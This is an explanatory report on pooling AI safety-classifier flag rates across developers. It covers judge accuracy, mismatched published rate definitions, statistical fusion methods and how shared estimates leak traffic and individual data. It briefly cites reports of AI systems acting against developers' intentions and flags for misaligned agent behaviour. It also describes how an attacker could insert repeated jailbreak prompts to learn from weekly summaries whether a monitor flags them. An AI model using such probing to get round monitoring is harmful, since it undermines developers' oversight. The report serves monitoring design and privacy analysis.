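Ordinary validation figures are a poor guide to how well a classifier detects rare events. Anthropic's study of 4.46 million Claude.ai conversations from April 2025 describes, in its appendix, refining definitions until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. That may be enough for studying common topics. But if an event occurs at a rate of 10 per 10,000, a classifier that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect human reviewer 99.9% of the time.

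Low sensitivity can also leave the Rogan–Gladen formula with no signal to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that an AI judge checking agents that carried out transactions in a live product caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. On one data set the judge flagged nothing, and a fusion node would wrongly treat that zero as evidence of a low rate.

Using a shared test set also means assuming that a classifier is equally accurate on every developer's conversations. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with two models answering exam questions and a third judging the answers. He measures the judge's accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the fraction of negatives correctly labelled. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on Gemma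 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen 2.5's. In biology, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. When a judge's accuracy differs this much between models, a correction based on shared calibration can reverse their ranking, and Fiedler reports a case where it ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

Fiedler's judges graded exam answers, but a misuse classifier could fail in the same way if its developer tuned it on one model's style of reply. The shared set would need conversations with every developer's models, and new conversations after each release.

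There is a working precedent for measuring classifiers from totals alone, but only within one company. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google plans to estimate the true-positive rate of safety classifiers on Android phones without seeing the content that triggered them. Google can impose a common definition because it controls the software on all the phones, whereas AI developers would have to negotiate one.

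### Published rates and their definitions

The rates developers published in 2025 and 2026 use very different definitions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users and messages show signs of distress. Williams and colleagues count unsafe replies. In *Who’s in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic, summarising that study, calls the potential for distortion severe when the user's independent judgment is fundamentally compromised. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the share of live traffic that Anthropic's newer jailbreak defence refuses.

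| Source | What it counts | Unit | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 7 |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | Messages | 1 |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 15 |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 5 |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 15 |
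| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 3 |
| Williams and colleagues | Unsafe assistance with self-harm | Replies | 0.37 |
| Williams and colleagues | Encouraging harmful dependency | Replies | 3.2 |
| Anthropic | Potential for severe disempowerment | Conversations | 1 to 10 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Refusals by the jailbreak defence | Production traffic | 5 |

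No two figures from different companies have the same definition and unit. No single factor converts between units either. OpenAI's rate per user is seven times its rate per message for psychosis or mania, five times for emotional attachment and three times for suicide, where the definition also changes. Even the similar rates of 3 and 3.2 for emotional reliance measure different things, since the first counts messages that suggest a user is attached to ChatGPT and the second counts replies that encourage dependency.

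Anthropic has a classifier for suicide and self-harm too, which it uses to show users a banner with crisis resources. Anthropic says the classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, which OpenAI's count of explicit signs of intent would presumably leave out. If the two companies exchanged rates, part of the difference would reflect how much fiction their users write. The pipeline stage at which a rate is measured matters even more. According to United Nations University, the first stage of the Constitutional Classifiers++ system flags about 5.5% of exchanges, which is 110 times the final refusal rate.

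OpenAI has trouble comparing its own figures over time. In its 2025 post on sensitive conversations, it warned that future measurements may not be comparable, and reported that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI calls the production rates for GPT-5.5 "not fully comparable" with its earlier forecasts because it had changed its simulation pipeline. Developers that wanted to pool flag rates would have to agree in advance on the definition, the unit and the stage of the pipeline, and keep the old version running whenever they changed any of these.

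### The variance of a flag rate

The formula used so far for the measurement variance R assumes that the classifier flags each of n conversations independently with probability p. The number of flags, K, then has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p), which is almost exactly np when p is small. The flag rate is z = 10,000·K/n, so its variance is

R = (10,000/n)² · np = 10,000·x/n

where x = 10,000·p is the true rate per 10,000. With x = 10 and n = 100,000, the expected number of flags is 100 and R is 1. The measured rate will fall between about 8 and 12 in 95% of weeks. A count near 100 is close to Gaussian, so the Kalman filter's equations are safe here.

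A bigger worry is that flags may not be independent. If every attacker produces five flagged conversations, 100 flags represent only 20 attackers, and the variance of the count is five times what it would be if the flags were independent. Counting flagged users instead of flagged conversations would remove most of this dependence, but the developers would then have to agree on what counts as one user.

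The variance formula also contains x, the true flag rate, which is unknown. If each developer substitutes its own measured rate, the fused estimate is biased downwards. Suppose two developers each sample 10,000 conversations and flag 2 and 6. Their calculated variances are 2 and 6, so the lower reading gets three times the weight and the fused rate is 3 per 10,000. The combined logs contain 8 flags in 20,000 conversations, or 4 per 10,000. A developer with no flags would calculate a variance of zero, which implies infinite precision.

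The remedy is to compute every variance from the same rate, for example the last fused estimate, x₀. Each developer's precision is then n/(10,000·x₀), where n is its sample size, and its precision times mean is K/x₀, where K is its number of flags. The other factors are constants, so for a single shared rate, fusing in information form amounts to adding up the developers' sample sizes and flag counts.

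### Rare events and pooled counts

Some of the most serious failures are too rare for a Gaussian error model to fit. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, the chance of seeing no case in n conversations is about e^(−n/1,000,000), which falls to 5% at n = 3 million. A developer that checks 100,000 conversations a day therefore needs 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and three such developers together need 10. If their classifiers catch only 60% of cases, these times rise to 50 and about 17 days.

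This gain again requires a common state. If only one developer's model has the fault, three developers still need 30 days. One case also may not be enough to reveal a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. At a rate of one in a million, a 95% chance of at least ten cases requires 15.7 million conversations, which takes one developer 157 days and three developers 52. These cases would also reach the fusion node only if every developer already had a classifier for the failure. Pooled counts help measure known failures faster, but someone has to read or summarise the conversations to find unknown ones.

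For known failures, a Poisson-gamma model does the pooling without a Kalman filter. Let λ be the number of cases per million conversations. If a developer sees K cases in E million conversations (its exposure), the Poisson probability of that count is proportional to

λ^K · e^(−Eλ)

Earlier knowledge about λ is expressed as a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ). This distribution has mean a/b and works like an earlier sample with a cases in b million conversations. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, which gives another gamma distribution with parameters a + K and b + E. Data from other developers are added the same way.

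Here are three developers after ten days, with a weak prior centred on one case per million:

| | Cases | Conversations (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer A | 0 | 1 |
| Developer B | 2 | 1 |
| Developer C | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The estimate is 3.5/3.5, or one case per million, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.3. Even with a count of zero, A would estimate 0.33 per million from only its own data and the prior, with an interval from almost zero to 1.7. Unlike Gaussian intervals, these never include negative rates. Williams and colleagues use a closely related method when they estimate a rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K flags in N replies, which keeps a zero count from producing a rate of zero.

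The Poisson-gamma model can also give old data less weight. Multiplying both totals by 0.9 each week, before adding new data, keeps the estimate the same but increases its variance, much as the Kalman filter's prediction step does. For one shared rate, the model therefore does everything the filter does, and it also works when counts are small. The Kalman filter is more useful when the state has several linked parts, such as a shared rate plus an offset for each developer, because the gamma distribution has no equally simple update for sums of unknown rates.

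Both methods need the exposure, which is the number of conversations behind the incidents, and published incident reports seldom include it. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, found the exposure in only one of its sources. A list of incidents without it cannot be included in the sum.

### Jumps after releases and classifier updates

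The Kalman filter assumes that the rate drifts in small steps, but a model release can raise or lower it suddenly. Williams and colleagues measured hateful content at 1.1 per 10,000 replies for GPT-5, 3.8 for GPT-5.1, 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. Although the rate for the median category varied more between weeks than between models, the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

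A large jump in the true rate shows up as a large gap between prediction and measurement, z − m′. If the filter's assumptions are right, this gap has mean zero and variance P′ + R when there is no jump. In the earlier example, where a developer samples 50,000 conversations a week, P′ and R both settle at 2, so the gap's standard deviation is 2. If a new model raises the true rate from 10 to 20, the gap will be about 10, or five standard deviations. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million weeks.

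Without this check, the filter would move only halfway to the new rate each week, giving estimates of 15, 17.5 and 18.8, and its reported variance would stay at 1. With the check, any gap above three standard deviations could trigger a much larger prediction variance. If P′ is set to 100, the gain is 0.98 and the estimate moves to 19.8 at once. A developer knows its own release dates, so it could also raise the drift variance for that week in advance.

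Small jumps are harder to catch. A rise of 3 flags per 10,000 produces a gap of 1.5 standard deviations in the first week. The filter then adapts, so the gap shrinks to 1.5 flags per 10,000 in the second week and 0.75 in the third. Directly comparing the flag counts from the old model's last month and the new model's first month would be a more sensitive test.

In a federated filter, a jump in one developer's reading also changes the estimate that the others receive. In the earlier example with three developers, A supplied half of the total precision. If A's reading jumps from 10 to 20 while B's and C's stay at 10, the fused estimate rises to 15, and B and C receive an alarm about a change in A's model. Comparing the gaps before fusing would prevent this. A large gap at only one developer suggests a change in that developer's offset, while similar gaps at all of them suggest a change in the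 shared part.

A classifier update produces the same pattern as a model release, since both change one developer's offset. The developer can tell them apart by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample for a week. Any difference between their flag rates must come from the classifiers.

Slow changes can be just as ambiguous. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why, but its possible explanations include a different user base, a change in who gives feedback, and users growing more comfortable with sensitive topics. If a second developer using the same definition found a similar rise, a change in Anthropic's own user base would be less likely to be the full explanation.

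### Letting the data decide how much to pool

Pooled counts treat all developers as having the same rate, and separate estimates treat them as unrelated. A hierarchical model estimates how much the developers differ and pools accordingly. It assumes that the true rates scatter around a common mean with variance D, and moves each reading towards that mean:

estimate = mean + D/(D + R) · (reading − mean)

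Suppose three developers measure flag rates of 14, 7 and 9 per 10,000, each with R = 1. The mean is 10 and the variance between the readings is 13. Sampling error accounts for 1 of that, so D is about 12. Each reading moves a thirteenth of the way to the mean, to 13.7, 7.2 and 9.1. If the readings were 11, 9.2 and 9.8, their variance would be 0.84, less than sampling error alone would produce on average. D would then be zero, and the model would give all three developers a rate of 10.

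This approach needs no assumption about how rates change over time, and it avoids averaging rates that measure different things. But it can't separate differences due to the models from those due to the users or the classifiers. It also estimates D poorly when there are few developers. With readings of 14, 7 and 9, a 95% interval for D runs from about 2.5 to more than 500. Collecting more weeks of data barely narrows the interval if the offsets are constant, because there are still only three offsets.

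Developers could instead agree on a value of D for each signal. It is safer to set D too high than too low, because a high value keeps each estimate close to the developer's own reading, and developers lose little compared with working alone. If D is too low, the model pulls the estimate for a developer with a real problem towards the average, which makes the problem look smaller.

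## What a recipient can reconstruct from a shared estimate

To pool their flag rates, developers each have to send some numbers to someone else. A week of monitoring produces two counts, the conversations sampled and the conversations flagged, and a local filter's summary is also two numbers. Unless the developer adds noise or encryption, a recipient who knows the filter's settings can usually recover both counts from the summary.

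### From the summary to the counts

In the example with three developers, A sent the pair (1.083, 11). The fusion node has A's share of the prior, so it can subtract that share to get (1, 10), which corresponds to a measured rate z of 10 flags per 10,000 with variance R = 1.

The variance then gives the sample size. With p = z/10,000 as the fraction flagged, the binomial formula for R rearranges to

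n = 10⁸ · p(1 − p)/R

For A, p is 0.001 and n comes to 99,900. Multiplying by p gives 99.9, or about 100 flags. The same steps work for B and C:

| Developer | Summary sent | After subtracting the prior | Rate per 10,000 | Conversations sampled | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.083, 11 | 1, 10 | 10 | 99,900 | 100 |
| B | 0.583, 7.5 | 0.5, 6.5 | 13 | 64,900 | 84 |
| C | 0.333, 3.75 | 0.25, 2.75 | 11 | 27,500 | 30 |

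When a developer computes R from its own measured rate, a recipient can read the sample size n directly from the second number of the remaining pair, z/R, which is almost exactly n/10,000. A's 10, B's 6.5 and C's 2.75 are their sample sizes in units of 10,000 conversations.

Recovery is just as easy if developers compute every variance from a common rate x₀, which removes the bias towards low readings. The sample size is then 10,000·x₀ times the precision, and the number of flags is x₀ times the second number. A recipient needs to know which formula the developer used. Someone who wrongly assumed a common rate of 12 would conclude that A had sampled 120,000 conversations and flagged 120. But developers have to agree on a formula before they can fuse estimates, so every participant would know it.

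Rounding the summary doesn't help much. If A rounds both numbers to three decimals, the recipient can still work out the exact number of flags, and the sample size to within about five conversations.

### Precision as a disclosure of traffic

If the recipient also knows A's sampling rate, it can work out A's total traffic. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 99,900 means about 10 million conversations that week. If the recipient doesn't know the rate but the rate stays constant, it can still track A's growth, because a 20% larger sample means 20% more traffic. If the pooling agreement requires all three developers to sample at the same rate, the recipient can use the table to calculate their shares of the combined traffic: 52%, 34% and 14%.

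This leak is less common in other uses of filtering. *Distributed Fusion Estimation with Protecting Exogenous Inputs* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers local filters that send estimates and covariance matrices to a fusion centre while hiding an outside influence on the state, such as a household's power consumption. In the paper's model, the covariance contains no information about that influence, so the filters add noise only to the estimates. But a flag rate's variance depends on the sample size, so a developer that added noise only to its estimate would still disclose its traffic volume through the variance.

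A developer can avoid this by sampling the same number of conversations every week, whatever its traffic. The precision then shows only that traffic was at least as large as the sample. If developers also want to hide their relative sizes, they all have to use the same sample size, which can't be larger than the smallest developer can supply. With 27,500 conversations each, the fused variance in the example would rise from 0.5 to about 1.

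A developer could also multiply R by an undisclosed factor, for example to allow for flags that come in clumps. The recipient would then get the wrong sample size, but could still track weekly changes in it if the factor stayed constant. Neither method hides the flag rate, which is the second number divided by the first.

### Undoing a sequence of estimates

Sometimes a recipient sees only a series of estimates, such as the line on a chart, without their precisions. Solving the Kalman update equation for the measurement gives

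z = m′ + (new m − m′)/K

The prediction m′ is last week's estimate, so a recipient can work out this week's measurement from two successive estimates and the gain K. In the first worked example, the estimate rose from 10 to 12 with a gain of two thirds, so the measured rate must have been 13. Once the gain has settled at one half, each week's measurement is twice the new estimate, minus the old one.

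Anyone who knows the drift variance Q and the measurement variance R can compute the gain. *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?* (Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy, 2019) points out that a Kalman filter's covariance depends only on the model's parameters and not on the data. Smoothing therefore reduces the variation in a chart without hiding the weekly readings. *Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure* (Liu, Kawano and Cao, 2026) proves that, without added noise, the steady-state Kalman filter leaks the most of all the stable linear estimators it considers.

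A recipient who also gets the precisions can recover A's measurement without knowing the gain, and only has to keep the previous message. Suppose A's filter runs without resets, so that its own last estimate serves as its prior. Last week A sent (1.083, 11). With Q = 1 and a sharing factor of one third, the drift variance is 3, and the prediction step turns this pair into (0.255, 2.588). If A now sends (1.255, 14.588), subtracting the predicted pair leaves (1, 12), so this week's measured rate was 12.

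The reconstructed readings can also expose events that the developer never announced. *State Estimation with Protecting Exogenous Inputs via Cramér-Rao Lower Bound Approach* (2024) gives an example from building management, where someone who receives estimates of the carbon dioxide level can work out how many people are inside. For an AI developer, the hidden event would be a model release or classifier update. In the earlier example of a release that raises the flag rate from 10 to 20, the filter's estimate takes weeks to catch up, but a recipient who reverses the filter recovers the reading of 20 in the first week.

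### When the reconstruction fails

If the recipient doesn't know the gain, a move in the estimate from 10 to 12 could mean a reading of 13, 14 or 20, for gains of two thirds, one half or one fifth. Watching for longer doesn't help, because once the gain has stabilized, the estimate moves each week by a random step with variance Q, whatever the value of R. With Q = 1, a developer with R = 2 has a gain of 0.5, and the gaps between its predictions and measurements have variance 4. A developer with R = 20 has a gain of 0.2 and gaps with variance 25. The variance of the weekly step is the variance of the gaps times the square of the gain, which is 1 for both developers.

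A recipient that doesn't know the gain can sometimes work it out, because counts are whole numbers. If the recipient knows that the sample is always 50,000 conversations, it knows that every reading must be a multiple of 0.2 per 10,000. If the developer also publishes its estimates to several decimals, the recipient can try different gains until all the reconstructed readings are multiples of 0.2.

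The reconstruction also fails when the filter takes in more numbers than it puts out. If a developer combines 20 categories of flags into one overall estimate, the recipient has one equation for 20 unknown readings and can recover only a weighted sum of them. Publishing a separate estimate for each category would remove that protection.

Rounding matters more for a series of estimates than for a summary pair, because undoing the filter magnifies the rounding errors. With estimates rounded to whole numbers and a gain of one half, a reconstructed reading could be wrong by up to 1.5 per 10,000, or 7.5 flags in a sample of 50,000. With a gain of 0.2, the largest error is 4.5 per 10,000. Rounding to one decimal gives much less protection, since at a gain of one half the reconstructed count is wrong by less than one flag.

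Publishing estimates less often hides the individual weekly readings, but the recipient can still recover a weighted average of them. If the developer publishes every fourth estimate and the gain is one half, that average covers four readings, and the latest has just over half of the weight.

Maity and Mai (2024), in *Ensuring System-Level Protection against Eavesdropping Adversaries in Distributed Dynamical Systems*, analyse what a recipient who misses some messages can learn about a system that settles towards a final state. They prove that if the messages contain the state itself, an eavesdropper who intercepts only a tiny fraction of them still learns the final state. If the messages contain only changes, the missed ones leave a lasting error in the eavesdropper's estimate. A flag rate never settles, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Still, one intercepted full estimate reveals a developer's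 current rate and the information the filter has accumulated from earlier weeks, while one intercepted report of new evidence reveals only a single week. Sending only new evidence offers no protection against the fusion node, which receives every message.

### Research on inverse filtering

Engineers call the general problem inverse filtering. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2017) summarizes it as "inform me about your state estimate and I will know your sensor characteristics". In a hidden Markov model, the state is one of a short list of conditions, and each observation is one of a short list of symbols. The filter outputs a posterior, which gives a probability for each condition.

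Suppose a developer's week is either calm or under attack, and the filter predicts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The classifier then reports a high count, which has probability 0.1 in a calm week and 0.6 in an attack. The filter multiplies each prediction by the matching probability to get 0.08 and 0.12, then rescales these to a posterior of 0.4 and 0.6. A recipient who sees only the posterior can divide it by the prediction to get 0.5 and 3, which are in the ratio 1 to 6, the same as 0.1 to 0.6. A low count has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, a ratio of 9 to 4, so the recipient can tell that the count was high.

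Mattila and colleagues prove that a recipient who knows the model can identify every observation after the first from the shared estimates, provided that all of the model's probabilities are positive and no two symbols have proportional probabilities across the states. The filter would respond to two such symbols in the same way. A recipient who knows how the state changes but not how accurate the sensor is can recover the sensor's probabilities as well, if every symbol has occurred at least once and no symbol's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. The recipient still can't tell which symbol has which name.

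The researchers tested the method on a system that infers sleep stages from the brain's electrical activity. The system had coded one patient's night as a sequence of 1,030 readings, each represented by one of five symbols. They reconstructed the sequence from the posteriors without knowing the sensor's accuracy, in under a second on an ordinary processor. When they added noise to the posteriors, the fraction of readings they recovered correctly fell, eventually to the one in five expected from guessing. They note that rounding could produce such noise.

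*Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the recipient knows how the state changes. It proves that two different models can't produce the same updates from every starting point if all the probabilities are positive and the model's matrices have full rank. For a model with X states, X + 1 sufficiently varied posteriors for each symbol are enough to tell models apart. In simulations with five states and three symbols, the paper's algorithm usually recovered the whole model from about 50 posteriors, although a rough theoretical estimate had suggested 375. The algorithm failed when a symbol had appeared too rarely, when the posteriors were too similar, or when an approximation within it broke down. A weekly feed would supply 50 posteriors in a year, so if a filter sorts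 weeks into a few conditions, keeping its settings secret may not protect it for long.

The results for hidden Markov models don't automatically carry over to Kalman filters, whose readings can take any value. For Kalman filters, *Inverse Kalman filtering problems for discrete-time systems* (Li, Wahlberg and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that reconstruct sensor parameters and raw measurements, and establishes when an observer can identify the unknowns from noisy or incomplete estimates. How much an observer can reconstruct depends heavily on what they already know. For example, the charts with R = 2 and R = 20 show that the estimates of a single drifting rate don't reveal the gain by themselves.

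In Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy's example of an "inverse Kalman filter", a drone tracked by an enemy radar uses its true position and imperfect observations of the radar's reactions to infer the radar's estimate of where it is. Despite the filter's name, this differs from the problem in the pooling scheme, where the recipient already has the estimate and wants the measurement behind it. The drone's situation is more like that of an attacker who knows what prompts they have sent, watches for bans and refusals, and tries to infer how much the developer has noticed.

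*Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-Adversarial Systems* (Singh, 2025) extends this approach to non-linear systems, non-Gaussian noise, unknown inputs and models that the observer must learn while filtering. These extensions would matter for small flag counts, where the Gaussian approximation fails. But the main target is still the opponent's estimate rather than their data.

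### What the counts leave out

Even a perfect reconstruction yields only counts, not the text of any conversation, who wrote it, or whether the classifier flagged it. There are about 10³⁴² ways to choose 100 flagged conversations from a sample of 100,000, and all of them produce the same summary. Whether individual conversations stay private therefore depends on what else the recipient knows.

If an observer knows the classifier's verdict on 99,999 of A's 100,000 sampled conversations, and 99 of those were flagged, then a total of 100 flags in the summary shows that the classifier flagged the remaining conversation too. The measurement variance R doesn't prevent this, because it describes how far the sample's flag rate may be from the underlying rate, while the number of flags within the sample is exact.

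A recipient is unlikely to know 99,999 verdicts but can get the same effect by comparing two summaries. Suppose a user asks A to delete their data and A sends a corrected summary for the week. If the reconstructed sample falls from 100,000 to 99,988 and the flags from 100 to 97, the user had 12 conversations in the sample, and the classifier flagged three of them.

Participants can also use subtraction to learn about each other. In the three-developer example, A can subtract the prior and its own pair from the fused total of (2, 22.25), which leaves (0.75, 9.25). From this, A learns that B and C together sampled about 92,500 conversations and had an average rate of 12.3. If B were the only other participant, A would have B's exact summary.

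Random sampling protects individual conversations, as long as the developer keeps secret which ones it sampled. Suppose the observer knows all but one of A's 10 million conversations, including the 10,000 that the classifier would flag, and A samples 1% of them. The number of flags in the sample then varies by about 10 from one draw to another. If the classifier would also flag the unknown conversation, the expected number rises by only 0.01. This protection disappears if A runs its classifier on every conversation.

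### Inserted conversations and narrow categories

An observer can also create records. Some classifiers flag conversations for later review without refusing anything, so an attacker can't tell from the replies whether a new jailbreak was flagged. With access to A's weekly summaries, the attacker could send the jailbreak many times and see whether the number of flags rises. If A samples 100,000 conversations at a rate of about 10 flags per 10,000 and Q is 1, the count normally differs from the prediction by about 16 flags. To cause a rise three times that size, the attacker would need to insert about 4,900 conversations if A samples 1% of its traffic, or about 50 if the 100,000 conversations are all of its traffic.

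An attacker can also use inserted conversations to estimate the sampling fraction, and from that A's total traffic. Suppose the attacker sends 10,000 prompts that the classifier is certain to flag, and the count rises by 100, give or take 20. The sampling fraction is then between 0.8% and 1.2%, which puts A's total traffic between about 8 and 12.5 million conversations. Thousands of blatant prompts would be hard to miss, though, and if A counted flagged users instead of flagged conversations, the attacker would need thousands of accounts. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy study the related question of how a target should move to learn as much as possible about the accuracy of the radar tracking it.

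Narrow categories are a more serious problem because they leak information without an attack. Suppose A reports a separate flag rate for agents that handle hospital prescriptions, and only one customer uses them. If a recipient calculates from the summary that there were 400 sampled conversations and six flags, both figures describe that customer alone. Anyone who knows which hospital group uses A's agents can identify the customer, even though the summary doesn't name it. The category also reveals part of what the conversations were about. If one person accounts for every conversation in a category about self-harm, a single flag discloses something about that person's state of mind.

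A might respond by withholding any category with fewer than 20 conversations, but an attacker can get around this rule. Suppose A checks all of its traffic, and the attacker knows that a particular customer had one conversation on an unusual topic. The attacker adds 19 harmless conversations on the same topic, which brings the category up to the minimum. If A then reports one flag, that flag almost certainly belongs to the customer.

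## How leakage is measured and why accuracy increases it

In the examples so far, recipients recovered exact counts. If a developer adds noise or shares only part of its estimate, a recipient gets a better guess of the counts, not their exact values, and the developer needs to measure how much better that guess is. Two common measures are mutual information and pointwise maximal leakage. For a Kalman filter, both generally rise as the estimate gets more accurate, although this doesn't always hold with pooling.

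### Two measures of leakage

Both measures compare an observer's beliefs about a secret X before and after seeing a released value y. For each possible value x of the secret, take the ratio f(x | y)/f(x), where f(x) is the probability (or density) that the observer gave to x beforehand and f(x | y) is the probability afterwards. Mutual information averages the logarithm of this ratio over all secrets and releases:

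I(X; Y) = average of log [f(x | y)/f(x)]

Pointwise maximal leakage takes one released value and finds the largest ratio:

ℓ(X → y) = log of the maximum over x of f(x | y)/f(x)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth 0.69 nats.

In the earlier two-state filter example, a developer's week is calm with probability 0.8 and under attack with probability 0.2. A high count triples the probability of an attack to 0.6, so the pointwise leakage is log 3, or 1.10 nats. A low count raises the probability of a calm week from 0.8 to 0.9, which leaks 0.12 nats. The mutual information is only 0.11 nats, because four weeks in five have a low count and the average also includes the state that each count makes less likely.

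*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) derives the second measure from a model of an attacker who may want to guess any function of the secret or maximize any non-negative payoff. It proves that the largest ratio is also the largest factor by which the release can improve the attacker's chance of success or expected payoff. The size of the improvement depends on the attacker's goal. Someone guessing whether the week is calm or under attack would be right 80% of the time without the count, but only 60% of the time after a high one. The same high count would triple the expected earnings of someone who is paid only if there is an attack.

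Both measures assume that the observer knows the joint distribution of the secret and the release, which includes the prior, the filter's settings and the size of any noise. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) therefore calls pointwise maximal leakage "context-aware", whereas differential privacy needs no prior. Anything else the observer knows must be added to the calculation explicitly, and it can raise or lower the measured leakage. In one example from Saeidian and colleagues, a release raises the probability of some value of the secret by a factor of 1.2. For an observer with a related clue, the factor is 1.11 or 1.25, depending on the clue.

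### Why the secret has to be named

Suppose developer A always samples 100,000 conversations, usually flags about 100, and this week reports 120 flags. The leakage depends on what the observer wants to know:

| Secret | What the observer already knows | Leakage of this report (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A's total traffic | The sample size is fixed | 0 |
| Whether A flagged one particular sampled conversation | The usual flag rate | 0.18 |
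| A's underlying flag rate | A prior with mean 10 and variance 4 | 1.20 |
| Whether A flagged one particular sampled conversation | All the other verdicts, including 119 flags | Nearly 7 |

In the second row, the probability of a flag rises from 0.0010 to 0.0012. In the last row, it rises from about 0.001 to 1, but the mutual information is still less than 0.01 nats. This is because almost all conversations are unflagged, so learning that one is unflagged reveals little. Mutual information is therefore a poor guide to individual users' privacy when the sensitive outcome is rare.

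The same problem arises in systems with several hidden quantities. *Privacy-Aware State Estimation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an eavesdropper's total error can grow without limit while its error on one confidential quantity stays bounded. A developer could truthfully report that outsiders can't reconstruct its 20 flag rates as a whole, even if they know the self-harm rate quite precisely. The paper's remedy is to choose the confidential quantities first, then make the eavesdropper's error on each one grow without limit.

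### Leakage of a Gaussian estimate

For a single Gaussian secret, mutual information depends only on two variances:

I = ½ log(V/P)

V is the observer's variance before the release, and P is the variance afterwards. If V is 4 and P is 1, the release leaks 0.69 nats. A more accurate release makes P smaller, so it leaks more. *A Mutual Information-Based Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) shows that the Kalman gain can be derived either by minimizing the error variance or by maximizing the mutual information between the state and the measurement.

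Pointwise leakage adds a term for how unusual the released value is:

ℓ = ½ log(V/P) + (y − mean of y)²/(2 · variance of y)

*Pointwise Maximal Leakage on General Alphabets* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for a single secret. *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information* (Liu, Kawano and Cao, 2025) extends it to secrets and releases with several components. The second term averages half a nat, but it has no upper limit because a Gaussian release can be arbitrarily far from its mean. A developer therefore can't promise that leakage will never exceed a budget ε, only that it will stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For one secret and δ = 0.05, the second term stays below 1.92 in 95% of weeks, so the required budget is the mutual information plus 1.92.

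This kind of promise has two weaknesses. The first is that the 1.92 remains in the required budget even if the release carries almost no information about the secret. If the correlation between them is only 0.01, the mutual information is 0.00005 nats, but the budget still allows the density of some value of the secret to rise by a factor of 6.8. When the release is 1.96 standard deviations from its mean, that value is 196 standard deviations from the secret's mean, so it is practically impossible both before and after the release. So for a single Gaussian rate, the informative part of the budget is the excess over 1.92, which is the mutual information.

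The second weakness is that the promise can fail after harmless processing. In an example from Saeidian and colleagues, the ratio is 1.2 or less with probability 5/6. If the recipient merges the four possible outputs into two, the ratio is always 1.33. Merging gives the recipient no new information, but every output now exceeds the limit of 1.2. Their paper proposes a guarantee of similar form that still holds after such processing.

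### The least private estimator

The theorem that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 compares the Kalman filter with other estimators that make a prediction and correct it by a fixed gain. The secret and the released quantity are both linear functions of the state. For any δ, the Kalman filter requires the largest budget ε of any estimator in the class, under these conditions:

- The state is stable, meaning that without new disturbances it would return to its long-run mean. This gives it a long-run distribution, which serves as the observer's prior.
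- Random disturbances can reach every component of the state.
- All noise is Gaussian, and no measurement, or combination of measurements, is free of it.
- No component of the secret is redundant.
- The secret is a linear function of the released quantity, as it is when the two are the same.
- The estimator adds no noise to its output.
- The estimators in the comparison are stable, so their initial errors die out.
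- The observer sees a single release from a filter that has settled.

The proof compares how uncertain the observer remains after seeing each estimator's output. The prior is the same in every case, so less uncertainty means more leakage. Each estimator outputs a weighted sum of past measurements, so the observer's best guess of the secret is also such a sum. The Kalman filter produces the weighted sum with the smallest error, so no other output can leave the observer less uncertain.

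The observer can reach this minimum when the secret is L times the released quantity, because L times the Kalman output is then the best possible guess of the secret. For secrets with several components, the proof also shows that the Kalman output is correlated with at least as many independent components as any other estimator's output.

### A worked case

Liu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a single state that keeps 0.8 of its deviation from the mean at each step. The disturbance and the measurement noise both have variance 1, δ is 0.05, and the state is both the secret and the released quantity. Their plot of the required budget against the gain peaks at the Kalman gain. The figures in this example are calculated from the paper's formulas.

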